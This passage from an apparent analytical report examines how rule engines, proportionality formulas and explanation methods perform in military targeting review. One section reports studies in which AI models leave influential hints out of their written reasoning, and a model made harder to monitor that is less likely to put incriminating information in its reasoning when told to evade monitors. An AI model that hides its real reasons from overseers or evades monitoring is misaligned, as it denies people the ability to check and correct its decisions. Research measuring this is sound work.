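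REGARD blocks any action that no rule covers. If two rules conflict, it applies the stricter one. In one example, a rule forbids deleting anything in a folder of user accounts, and another allows deletion in the administrator's folder inside it. REGARD blocks deletion in the administrator's folder too. The legal principle that a specific order overrides a general one would have allowed it, so a force that copied this design would be choosing caution over the usual reading of its orders.

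REGARD's explanations are limited. Each rule has an identifier, so an engineer could look up which rule applied, but the standard refusal for a website is a "404" error, the code for a page that a server cannot find. A targeting version would have to return the rule and the facts that matched it. Panigrahi and colleagues demonstrate REGARD on a web system and a network, but do not measure how many harmful responses it prevents or how many useful ones it blocks.

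*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) uses an ontology to assess the collateral damage from attacking an enemy AI system. The model's inputs describe that system, the means of attack, the civilian systems connected to it, and the likelihood, severity, extent and duration of the expected damage.

One of the two published rules marks an attack as a collateral damage risk if the attack is expected to cause such damage and the quality score of the target system's data is 0.5 or lower. The other calls for measures to reduce the damage if its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe".

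In their fictional case, a state plans a cyberattack on an enemy decision-support system that shares computers with civilian emergency services. The data quality score is 0.45, the probability of damage is 0.81 and the severity is "Severe", so both rules apply. The recommendation could be to delay the attack until the civilian services can be separated from the military system. Maathuis and Cools call the second rule fully auditable because a reviewer can trace which values triggered it.

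The reviewer can trace the 0.81 to the rule, but the scenario does not show how anyone would arrive at that number. The same severe damage at a probability of 0.74 would not trigger the rule. A higher grade of damage, such as "Catastrophic", would not trigger it either if the database stored it under that name, because the printed rule matches only the word "Severe". If nobody had estimated the probability, the rule would raise no flag because it would have nothing to match. A reviewer can find these gaps by reading two short rules, which is a real advantage of the approach, but rules that are easy to audit can still be inadequate. Adding more rules could close all the gaps described here.

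Neither rule compares the damage with the military advantage. The model has a place for a proportionality assessment, but the demonstration stops at the warning.

### Proportionality as a formula

A 2022 workshop paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, goes further by trying to express the main targeting duties as tests that software could run. It deliberately includes every step a commander would take, from listing the options to ranking those that remain. Kwik and van Engers also made the argument from foreseeability described earlier.

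The system takes in intelligence and the commander's goals. Learned models list the possible attacks, predict the possible results of each and their probabilities, and score those results for military advantage and civilian harm. To train the scoring model, people would label many possible results with numbers. Explicit rules then test each option. DARPA's CLARA programme also combines learned models with logical reasoning.

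The proportionality test divides the expected civilian harm (IH, for "incidental harm") by the expected military advantage (MA), and compares the result with a threshold, p:

IH / MA ≤ p

The formula labels the option "legal" if the condition holds and "illegal" otherwise. A second test selects the option with the lowest ratio, to represent the duty to minimise civilian harm. A third covers the duty to choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage.

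Suppose a commander is considering an ammunition depot, with p set at 0.2 and these invented scores:

| Option | Military advantage | Civilian harm | Harm divided by advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, by day | 50 | 12 | 0.24 |
| Depot, by night | 50 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Depot and nearby bridge, by night | 100 | 8 | 0.08 |

The attack by day fails the proportionality test, and the other two pass. The minimisation test then selects the attack on both the depot and the bridge because it has the lowest ratio of civilian harm to military advantage, even though it harms civilians more than attacking the depot alone would. Kwik and colleagues use a ratio because the law does not require commanders to give up too much military advantage to reduce harm. But if the commander only needs to destroy the depot, a lawyer would ask why the bridge is a target.

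The formula for similar targets is more obviously faulty because its result can depend on the order of the options. It selects the first option if the two offer a similar advantage and the first does less harm, and otherwise it selects the second. When the advantages are not similar, the duty does not apply, but the formula still selects the second option. Given a choice between the depot alone and the depot and bridge together, it selects whichever is listed second.

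These faults are fixable and understandable in an early position paper. They also show why formal rules need legal testing with awkward cases, since a lawyer who read only the English description of the duty would have found nothing wrong.

The threshold p is a more serious problem, because Kwik and colleagues give no method for setting it and its meaning depends entirely on the scales. If annotators scored harm from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100, every ratio would be ten times as large. The result also depends on whose judgement the annotators supply. If they rated the depot's advantage at 20 instead of 50, the attack by night would have a ratio of 0.25 and would become "illegal".

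If harm is scored in proportion to deaths and then averaged, a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 people gets the same score as the certain death of one. Many people would regard these as very different decisions, especially if a further check could rule out the 100 deaths, and a commander would want to know which one they face.

The explanation would list each test with its numbers and result, and it would be faithful to the rules. But "0.10 is below 0.2" explains very little if a neural network produced the 5 and the 50 that the 0.10 was calculated from. Kwik and colleagues argue that the legal tests must be transparent, but that the law is less demanding about how a commander estimates advantage and harm, because these estimates are qualitative and subjective.

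That last step is weak, because people usually have more need to give reasons for a subjective judgement, which nobody can check against a measurement. A commander who rated a depot's advantage at 50 could be asked what its loss would prevent the enemy from doing, whereas the scoring model would just output a number similar to its annotators' past ratings.

Nobody has built the system. Kwik and colleagues call it hypothetical and make no claim about whether it is feasible. They propose checking the learned parts statistically and the legal tests by formal and legal analysis, but leave both checks to later work. Their longer 2023 version, *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, also describes a hypothetical system.

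### Can rules weigh lives against advantage?

Critics of such models say that proportionality cannot be reduced to rules because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. They add that the advantage of destroying a depot depends on the rest of the campaign, and may be large just before an offensive and negligible after a ceasefire. Germany's position that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract is a version of this objection.

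Commanders already make the comparison, so they must have some way of relating the two, but being able to judge individual cases does not mean that anyone can write down a general exchange rate. Judges compare the seriousness of very different crimes when sentencing, and few people would want a ratio to replace the hearing. A formula would be more consistent than a group of commanders, but a bad value for p would affect every strike.

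A better reply is to limit the rules to blocking clear violations and referring everything else to a person. Many violations can be identified without weighing civilian harm against military advantage. A building is not a lawful target if nobody has established that it has a military use, so proportionality does not arise. The same is true of a clinic that has not lost its protection. A rule can also stop a nomination until someone repeats an out-of-date check for civilians, although the out-of-date check is not itself a violation.

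Rules can also compare attacks without measuring military advantage and civilian harm in a common unit. Attacking the depot by night offers the same advantage as attacking by day and would harm fewer civilians, so a rule can block the daytime attack unless someone records a reason for it, such as evidence that the ammunition will leave before dark. This rule needs no threshold, but a person still has to judge that the two attacks offer a similar advantage. The trace can show who made that judgment.

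A force might also set a numerical limit for extreme cases, such as blocking any attack on a single truck that would probably kill more than 50 civilians. The number is arbitrary, but if the rule can only block attacks, setting it too high just leaves more cases for people to decide. However, officers might start to treat 49 expected deaths as acceptable because the system did not block the attack, so the display should describe such a case as "not stopped by these rules" and never as "legal", the label in the formula.

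This smaller job leaves most of the difficult work with people. Suppose a staff has 100 nominations, and the rules stop 15 because there is no evidence of military use and 25 because the civilian check is out of date. This saves the staff from weighing 40 cases that were not ready, but someone still has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in the other 60, and the rules don't make those judgements any quicker. If a force claims that rules let it review all 100 in a few minutes, it has probably stopped weighing harm against advantage.

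The objection therefore applies to a formula that declares an attack lawful, but not to rules that can only stop a nomination or refer it to someone.

### Writing the rules and keeping them current

Panigrahi and colleagues concede that refusing every action without a matching rule puts an extra burden on the experts who must write and maintain rules for all possible actions. Even a modest set of ROE that distinguished six kinds of target, five areas and four levels of approval would have 120 combinations. If the staff had written rules for 100 of them, the other 20 would all go to a person. This is slow but safe, whereas allowing actions that match no rule would let through the cases that nobody had considered.

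Weng's thesis shows how small design choices add to the work of maintaining rules. It has separate rules for the most threatening aircraft, the second most threatening, and so on down to the fifth, because the ship had five weapons that could hit aircraft. There are five more such rules for ships and three for submarines. A new anti-aircraft weapon would need another rule, whereas a single rule that ranked all contacts would need no change.

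REGARD reduces the work with templates that fix the parts of a rule and the values each part may take. It also separates the administrator who runs the software from the expert who writes the rules, and keeps a history of changes for auditors. In a strike review, the expert would have to be someone with legal authority over the ROE. Smart recommends small ontologies with few connections between them, so that a change in one affects only the rules that use it. Staff could then add a new definition of a restricted area without retesting the rules about hospitals.

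Orders can change before engineers update the software. If a headquarters moves the boundary of a restricted area at 6 a.m. and an engineer updates the rule at noon, the system will apply the old order for six hours and still produce valid traces. Each rule should therefore record the number and date of the order it implements, and the system should refer every affected case once a newer order exists.

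Learned models also take work to keep current, but when a rule changes, a lawyer can read the change instead of inferring it from test results.

### When allies have different rules

Countries that fight together often have different rules of engagement, and applying the stricter rule doesn't fully resolve the conflict. Suppose Country A allows attacks on ammunition trucks anywhere in a district, and Country B forbids its forces to attack within 500 metres of a school. If a shared targeting system applies the stricter rule to everyone, A's aircraft must follow B's policy. If it applies each country's rules only to that country's aircraft, A may attack a truck near a school using a location that B supplied, and B's government may regard supplying the location as taking part in the attack.

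Each rule should specify whose weapons, bases and information it covers. The trace for the truck could then show that B's rule prevents the use of B's aircraft and information, and that A would need its own evidence to continue. This is clearer than a single refusal and lets A's legal adviser see what has to change.

Sometimes neither of two conflicting rules is stricter. One country may require a warning before an attack, while another forbids its forces to reveal that they are watching the target building. Refusing to act can also lead to deaths if the ROE require troops to protect a village under fire. Someone with authority over both forces has to settle such cases, but a loose coalition may have no such person.

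Governments often keep their ROE secret from allies, so a shared system might have to report to A's lawyer that B objects without showing which of B's rules applied. B's own lawyers could still inspect the full trace, which is probably the best that allies can do without sharing their rules.

### Who controls the vocabulary

Changing an ontology can change the outcome even when every rule stays the same. If a supplier moves pharmacies from "medical" to "shop" in its list of protected functions, the rule against nominating medical sites no longer protects any pharmacy in the city, yet the rule's trace still looks correct. The person who made the change may have been tidying the list for a logistics customer.

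This matters because companies build many of the platforms that hold the data. Palantir, which builds Maven, sells the data layer of its products under the name Ontology. If only the supplier can edit or fully inspect the definitions, the supplier has some control over who and what counts as protected, even though no law gives it that role.

Open standards solve part of this problem. The DIA model builds on Basic Formal Ontology, an international standard that no weapons supplier controls. Its maintainers at the University at Buffalo limit it to about 30 very general classes, such as "site", which are too general to settle whether a pharmacy is a medical site. The armed force itself has to write and own the more specific definitions that have legal consequences. It can also apply the safeguards suggested earlier for retrained models and include pharmacies in the test cases.

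A force that owns its definitions may still get different nominations if it moves them, with the same facts and rules, to another supplier's engine. In Smart's example of the building, open-world software returns "unknown" when queried about whether the building is military, while closed-world software returns "no". The force therefore has to repeat its tests after the move, even if it has edited nothing.

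## Can learned models explain their own conclusions?

The rules in a targeting system are applied to facts, many of which come from learned models. A rule engine's trace can show that a truck went forward as a possible target because the database lists it as a rocket launcher. If an image classifier supplied that fact, the trace can't show why the classifier identified the truck as a launcher, because nobody wrote a rule for recognising one.

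Engineers can inspect the classifier's whole calculation, but it consists of millions of multiplications. A printout of them all would be faithful to the calculation but useless to a lawyer. A usable explanation has to be much shorter, so it can always leave out something that affected the result.

### Four explanations of one picture

Suppose a drone photographs a flatbed truck on bare earth behind a bakery. The truck is carrying long drainage pipes, and an image classifier labels it "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.90.

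A saliency map highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the label. One method, occlusion, covers a patch of the picture, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls. If covering the pipes lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30, the pipes get an importance of 0.60. Covering the bare earth might lower it to 0.55, for an importance of 0.35, and covering the cab to 0.88, for an importance of 0.02. Another common method, Grad-CAM, calculates how sensitive the score is to each pattern that the network detects in one of its last layers, then highlights the places where the most influential patterns appear.

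The map gives good reason for doubt here, because the ground under a truck has nothing to do with what the truck is. But the map doesn't show what the classifier treated the pipes as.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different label. Software might repaint the bare earth as tarmac and find that the score drops to 0.45, low enough for the label to become "flatbed truck". The explanation is true of the classifier because the software ran the classifier on the altered picture. But many other changes could also flip the label, including some too slight for a person to see. Developers therefore have to limit the search to changes that mean something to people, and they may not think to include changes to the ground.

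A prototype comparison shows stored examples that resemble the picture. In some models the similarity to these examples produces the label. In others a separate search finds the examples afterwards, and they may have played no part in the result. *SAR-RAG* (2026) presents a system that recognises vehicles in radar images by retrieving the five most similar known images and taking the majority label. If a similar system found three launchers and two flatbeds for the truck, it would answer "rocket launcher", but a reviewer who saw all five pictures would know how close the vote was. The reviewer could also check whether the examples were labelled correctly and came from similar terrain. The comparison would not show why the pictures matched, which might be because all three launchers were standing on bare earth like the truck.

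A concept bottleneck is a model that must predict named features before it predicts the label, and must calculate the label from those features alone. For the truck, it might estimate "tubes" at 0.9, "raised mount" at 0.2 and "stabilising legs" at 0.1, then combine them with fixed weights:

launcher score = (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.53

At a threshold of 0.5, the model assigns the label "rocket launcher", and the reviewer can see that the label depends almost entirely on the tubes. An analyst who zooms in and recognises the tubes as drainage pipes can set "tubes" to zero, which lowers the score to 0.08 and removes the label. None of the other methods lets a person correct a conclusion so directly.

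A reviewer can inspect the final step of a concept bottleneck as easily as a written rule, but the estimate of 0.9 for "tubes" comes from an ordinary neural network. If every tube in the training pictures was on bare earth, the network may have learned to raise its estimate whenever it detects bare earth. The reviewer would then see a high estimate for "tubes" that was based partly on the ground. Developers also have to choose the features in advance and label them in thousands of pictures, and limiting the model to those features may reduce its accuracy.

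All four methods address only the first of the legal adviser's six questions, which is what the truck is.

### Testing a saliency map

To be faithful, a saliency map should mark every region that substantially influenced the output and no others, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans. Nobody has a correct map to compare against, so researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly.

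Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a map of what a model has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and made new maps at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a bird might be labelled as a chair, and trained a network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

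Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change the score, passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, which produces crisp outlines, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an ordinary edge detector, which finds outlines without any training, produces very similar pictures. For the truck, such a map would trace the pipes and the cab, and a reviewer would probably find it convincing, though it might show almost nothing about why the classifier chose its label.

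Later work has made that result less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed the modified tests. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that a map of random noise scores excellently on the first test, because noise never resembles the previous map. They also found that guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients when they covered the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the model's score. Both groups of researchers accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they dispute whether these tests are enough to rank one method above another.

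Covering the highlighted regions to test an explanation can give misleading results. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) studied satellite pictures of farmland, towns and other land cover. In one picture, a black rectangle over part of a field raised the classifier's score for farmland from 0.90 to 0.99. The classifier had learned from pictures without black rectangles, so its response to one was unreliable. In a thermal image, the zeros used to black out a region have no physical meaning. The paper also describes an earlier finding that Grad-CAM marked only one of five aircraft in a scene because it averages its measurements over the whole picture. A Grad-CAM map of a convoy could likewise mark only some of the vehicles.

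Klotz and colleagues then rated how consistently ten measures of explanation quality behaved under small and large disturbances, with 1 as the ideal. The two measures of faithfulness scored only 0.56 and 0.60. All five explanation methods still beat random maps on both measures, so the maps carried some information. A truck is also more compact than a field, so covering it is more likely to have a clear effect. But a supplier who advertises a faithfulness score should have to state what the testers replaced the removed pixels with, because that choice can change the result.

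### Radar images with the vehicle removed

Radar works at night and through cloud, and armed forces have been developing ways to recognize vehicles automatically in radar images for decades. The standard test set, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s and contains ten types of military vehicle. Modern networks correctly identify the vehicle in about 99 per cent of its test images.

In the single-author preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) examined how much recognition success depends on the vehicle. Shaya trained and tested one type of network on whole images, on a square around the vehicle, and on the background with that square blanked out, then repeated this on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene.

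| What the network received | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Guessing at random | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The network still identified the right military vehicle in nearly three-quarters of the MSTAR images after the vehicle was removed, leaving only a thin frame of ground. Each vehicle type in that collection evidently has recognisable ground around it.

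The vehicle alone is also enough for a high score, so the background figures by themselves do not prove that a network trained on whole images uses the ground. The results on new scenes are better evidence. When Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on factories, towns and woodland, the network that had never received the surroundings scored eight percentage points higher than the one trained on whole images, which the ground had misled. The real effect could be larger, because the square around the vehicle, which the better network did receive, also includes some ground.

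Saliency maps can reveal this kind of fault. Shaya cites a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing, who applied Grad-CAM to a network that was 97.6 per cent accurate on MSTAR and found that it relied on the ground to identify six of the ten vehicles. A weapon reviewer with such maps for thousands of test images would have a strong reason to demand tests in new terrain. An adviser with one map and a few minutes would learn much less, because a bright patch of ground could be a quirk of that image or of the mapping method.

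Recent papers try to improve importance maps or replace them. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) finds that existing maps cover targets incompletely and lose detail, and proposes a method that highlights targets more precisely. This is an improvement if the network uses the whole vehicle, but if it uses the ground, a map that neatly covers the vehicle is less faithful than a messy one. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) objects that importance maps and typical examples often neglect the physics of radar, and tries to make the features inside the network interpretable instead. The objection is serious for users because a bright spot in a radar image may be a metal corner that happened to reflect the signal back, and an analyst can't tell from the highlighting which part of the truck it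 was.

Shaya also tested what happens when a vehicle is missing from the reference library. He trained a network on low-angle images of all 40 types, but on steep-angle images of only 30. When shown steep images of the other ten types, the network was right 9 per cent of the time and identified almost 90 per cent of the images as one of the 30 types it had seen from that angle. Adding steep images of those 30 types made the network worse at recognising the other ten, since it would have been right 22 per cent of the time with no steep images in its training.

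A prototype comparison could make such a mistake look well supported, because there is always a most similar image, even when the right vehicle isn't in the library. Shaya suggests a remedy that doesn't require understanding how the network works. The force knows the angle of each image, so software can compare it with the angles in the library for each candidate vehicle and send the case to an analyst if the gap is large. A rule engine could apply this check and show it in a proof trace.

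### A source, a rationale and a computation

A large language model can answer "why?" in fluent prose, which a saliency map cannot do. Suppose an analyst asks why the truck is on the list, and the model replies that the truck is a rocket launcher, that patrol report 14 places a launcher behind the bakery, and that the long tubes in the picture match. The reply cites a source, report 14, and gives a rationale, the sentence that connects the report and the tubes to the conclusion. Neither the source nor the rationale is the computation inside the network that produced the reply.

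The analyst can open report 14 to check the source. If it describes a launcher behind the bakery, the claim has some support, and for a strike review this may matter more than how the model arrived at the claim. But a correct citation does not prove that the model used the report. The model may have taken "rocket launcher" from the classifier's label on the map and then found a document that fitted. The report may still be good evidence in that case, but it would be wrong to assume that the model had weighed it against the picture.

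One test is to remove report 14 and ask the model again several times. If it still answers "rocket launcher" in nine runs out of ten, it did not need the report to reach that answer. Repeating the question matters because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a language model can give different answers and different explanations for identical inputs. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers less accurate.

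A rationale is harder to check than a source. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes between whether a rationale reflects how the model reached its answer and whether the answer depended on the rationale at all. Reasoning written before the answer may have helped cause it, because the model takes its own earlier words as input, but an explanation written afterward cannot have. The paper warns that a rationale with no connection to the decision becomes "a fabricated paper trail".

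Models that interpret images have the same problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) examines models that answer questions about infrared images, which record heat instead of visible light. A model can give the right answer with an explanation that has nothing to do with heat. For example, it might correctly report a truck with a warm engine but mention green paint in its explanation, which the sensor could not have recorded. A test that scores only the answers would count this as a success.

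Some self-explanations can be tested. Researchers can ask a model for the smallest edit to the input that would change its answer, make the edit, and run the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at proposing such edits. It also found that prompting models with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to change the answer. The prompts made the explanations more convincing but less faithful, and a supplier who tunes explanations until officers like them could easily do the same.

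### Hints that the reasoning left out

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers hoped this text would show people what had influenced a result. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether it did. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with other models.

The experimenters gave the models multiple-choice questions and added a hint that pointed to one of the answers. The six types of hint included a user's opinion, a visual pattern, information in the file's metadata and material obtained improperly. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. According to Young, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Reasoning that left out the hint was, on average,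 longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

These rates apply only to answers that a hint had changed, not to all of Claude's reasoning. But those are the answers that matter in a strike review. If an officer's remark that "this looks like a launcher" had changed the model's answer in 100 cases, and Claude's rate applied, a reviewer reading the reasoning would find the remark in 25 of them. The other 75 would look like independent assessments that agreed with the officer.

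Young used 498 questions to test 12 models that anyone can download and run. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models, and a model's family and training predicted it better than size did. Hints in the form of a user's opinion, probably the most common kind on a military staff, had one of the lowest rates, at 53.9 per cent. So the low figures from 2025 don't hold for all language models, but a force can't assume that an untested model has a high rate.

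The measurement is uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, though final answers are also shorter and omit much for that reason alone. Either way, if a system shows officers only the final answer, they miss much of the information in the reasoning.

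Reasoning models seem to be an improvement on models that answer directly. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned influential cues significantly more often. A reviewer who finds the officer's remark mentioned in the reasoning learns of a possible bias, but learns very little if no such cue is mentioned.

Young also describes a method that avoids the problem for some tasks. A language model translates the question into a program, possibly in Datalog, and an ordinary rule engine runs it. The steps shown are then the ones that produced the answer. This could work for checking whether a report is less than 30 days old. It doesn't work for open-ended judgements that nobody can express as a program, and a person would still have to check that the model had translated the order correctly.

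### Written reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its reasoning was less able to detect what it was doing. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

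OpenAI based these findings largely on adversarial tests, in which testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the findings don't show that Astra would mislead an analyst who asked an ordinary question about a truck. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and its other tests indicated that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But the findings show that a model's reasoning can become less readable from one version to the next even as the model improves in other ways, so testers would have to measure readability again after each update. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading their reasoning.

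The decline could go further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times, so the model can do more of its work without writing text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning readable. If these fears prove right, an armed force whose review procedure relies on written reasoning could find that newer models no longer provide it.

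### A military prototype on paper

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) uses mocked-up screens in three scenarios to show how several of these methods might look to an officer. The white paper is by HENSOLDT, a German defence electronics company, and Fraunhofer IOSB, a research institute. It does not describe a fielded system or a test with users.

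In the first scenario, a submarine's periscope camera detects three vessels, and the software cannot determine whether one is civilian or military. It displays a warning with the scores for both labels and the possible consequences of choosing wrongly. The officer must click to continue, and the software logs the click. It then displays a saliency map for each label. The map for "military" highlights something at the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision with what is evidently a fishing boat.

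The white paper supports this scenario with results from a real classifier on a photograph of a whaling ship. The top label was "training ship" at 28 per cent, followed by "patrol boat" at 20 per cent. The developers made the maps by hiding random parts of the picture and measuring the effect on the score. The maps highlighted the harpoon for the military label and the rigging for the civilian one.

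The saliency map was useful here because it showed the officer where to look, and the officer could use their own knowledge to interpret what was there. But the warning appeared only because the two scores were low and close together. If the classifier had labelled the whaler "patrol boat" at 85 per cent, the design as described would not have produced a warning, and the officer might never have opened the map. Shaya's experiment with the incomplete library suggests that a network may well label an unfamiliar type as a familiar one. A safer design would show the map for every military label, though officers who had to click through hundreds of maps might soon stop reading them.

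In the second scenario, an aircraft monitoring the area around a military camp detects a group of people approaching. Bar charts show how much their number, speed and direction contributed to the threat assessment. The software gives similar scores to "playing" and "running", so the officer points a camera at the group and sees children playing. Again, the officer resolves the uncertainty by looking more closely, and the explanation helps by showing that a closer look is needed.

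The officer may also have information that the system lacks, such as a radio call from a guard. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Cerutti and colleagues, 2019) argues that explanation should therefore work in both directions. Users should be able to tell the system what they know, a property the paper calls "tellability", and the system should adjust its conclusions. In the submarine scenario, the officer identifies the harpoon, but the white paper does not describe any way for that correction to reach the classifier before it has to classify another whaler.

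The third scenario replaces the charts with a chat assistant. An enemy armoured vehicle stops near a school, and the operator asks whether the vehicle is now an eligible target. The assistant refers to the standing procedures and says no because of the school. Later a drone finds wounded soldiers near the vehicle, and the assistant again says there is no valid target. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB suggest building the assistant from a knowledge graph of the rules and a language model that retrieves relevant documents. They acknowledge that language models lack interpretability and that outdated or wrong documents could lead to bad advice.

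A refusal would look the same on the screen whether it came from a rule engine or a language model. If a rule engine blocked the vehicle, the operator could ask for the proof trace. If the language model wrote the refusal after retrieving a page of procedures, the operator could read that page, but the model's rationale might not be the real reason. This difference matters more when the assistant calls a target valid. In the same scenario, it reports that a second group of vehicles has passed certain coordinates and is now a valid target. The operator verifies this and approves it, but the white paper does not say what the operator checked. The display should at least mark which sentences come from a rule engine and which from a language model, and no reply from the language model should count as clearance.

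## How much performance does explainability cost?

A force that cannot get reliable explanations from an opaque model could use a simpler one that people can follow. Critics usually object that simpler models make more mistakes. If they do, a simpler model would wrongly nominate more people and objects as targets, and to compensate, its explanations would have to help reviewers reject at least the extra ones.

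### DARPA's chart

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked researchers for new or modified machine learning techniques. Gunning and Aha explain the reasoning behind it in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Early rule-based systems were too brittle for real conditions, and the learned models that followed performed much better but were opaque. Gunning and Aha saw what "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. In their chart, deep learning has the highest performance and the lowest explainability, and the reverse is true of decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions.

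DARPA's explainable AI programme began in 2017 with eleven teams. Some tried to make deep learning produce more understandable features, some built models with a clearer structure, and others experimented on black-box models to infer approximate explanations. DARPA hoped to give designers more options for balancing performance against explainability.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a persistent critic of the chart. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018. Gunning and Aha call the chart "notional" and did not present it as a measurement, so the dispute is over whether it is roughly right.

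DARPA's managers had softened their view of the trade-off between explainability and performance by the time the programme ended in 2021. They reported some evidence that explainability could improve performance, because training a system to explain itself gives it more to learn from, though they did not expect this in every case.

### Tables

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her strongest evidence is for structured data, which comes in tables where each column has a clear meaning, such as a person's age or the date of an inspection. An interpretable model for such data might be a short list of if-then rules or a scorecard that adds up points.

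One of her examples is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. According to Rudin, a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. She also helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms her team compared on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1 per cent.

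*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why this happens. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that noise makes such ties common, and that when a great many models tie, some are likely to be simple.

Noise in the data limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose a table records each truck's route, owner and departure time. Of every 100 trucks that left one depot at night, 70 carried ammunition and 30 carried flour, but their entries in the table are identical. A neural network that labels them all "ammunition" will be right about 70, and so will a one-line rule. No model using only those columns can do better, because they don't distinguish the trucks carrying flour from those carrying ammunition.

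Christo's score of seven in the Airwars story came from similar data. His phone contacts and movements are only loosely connected with whether he belonged to the opposing army. If Rudin is right, an opaque model would be little more accurate than an interpretable one on such data, and a supplier who insists on an opaque model should have to demonstrate that it is more accurate.

But a simple model that is as accurate as an opaque one can still be bad. The rule about night departures is clear, but it is wrong about 30 trucks in 100. Equal accuracy also creates a problem for individuals, because two models that each classify 900 of 1,000 people correctly could disagree about as many as 200 of them if they make their mistakes on different people. Someone like Christo could be above the threshold under one model and below it under the other, and overall accuracy would be no reason to prefer either.

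### Images and graphs

Rudin accepts that a more powerful model has room to improve on images, because a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so the label has little noise. Rudin says this is why very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language.

She has nevertheless argued, in 2021 slides published by the Philadelphia Fed, that interpretable models can match a black box's accuracy in vision too. This is consistent with the dominance of neural networks only if "interpretable" means something looser for images. The three rules that match COMPAS fit on an index card, whereas an interpretable vision model is still a neural network, and a reviewer may be able to follow only its last step, as with the concept bottleneck described earlier. Even when both match a black box's accuracy, a reviewer therefore gets much less explanation from an interpretable vision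 model than from an interpretable model for tabular data.

A fair test would train both models on the same pictures, tune them with equal effort, and compare them in places that neither had seen. Shaya's radar experiment met much of this standard, although it tested a restriction on the model's input rather than an explanation. Removing the surroundings lowered the network's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on familiar scenes but raised it by eight on new ones. A supplier who tested only on familiar scenes would have seen only the drop in accuracy.

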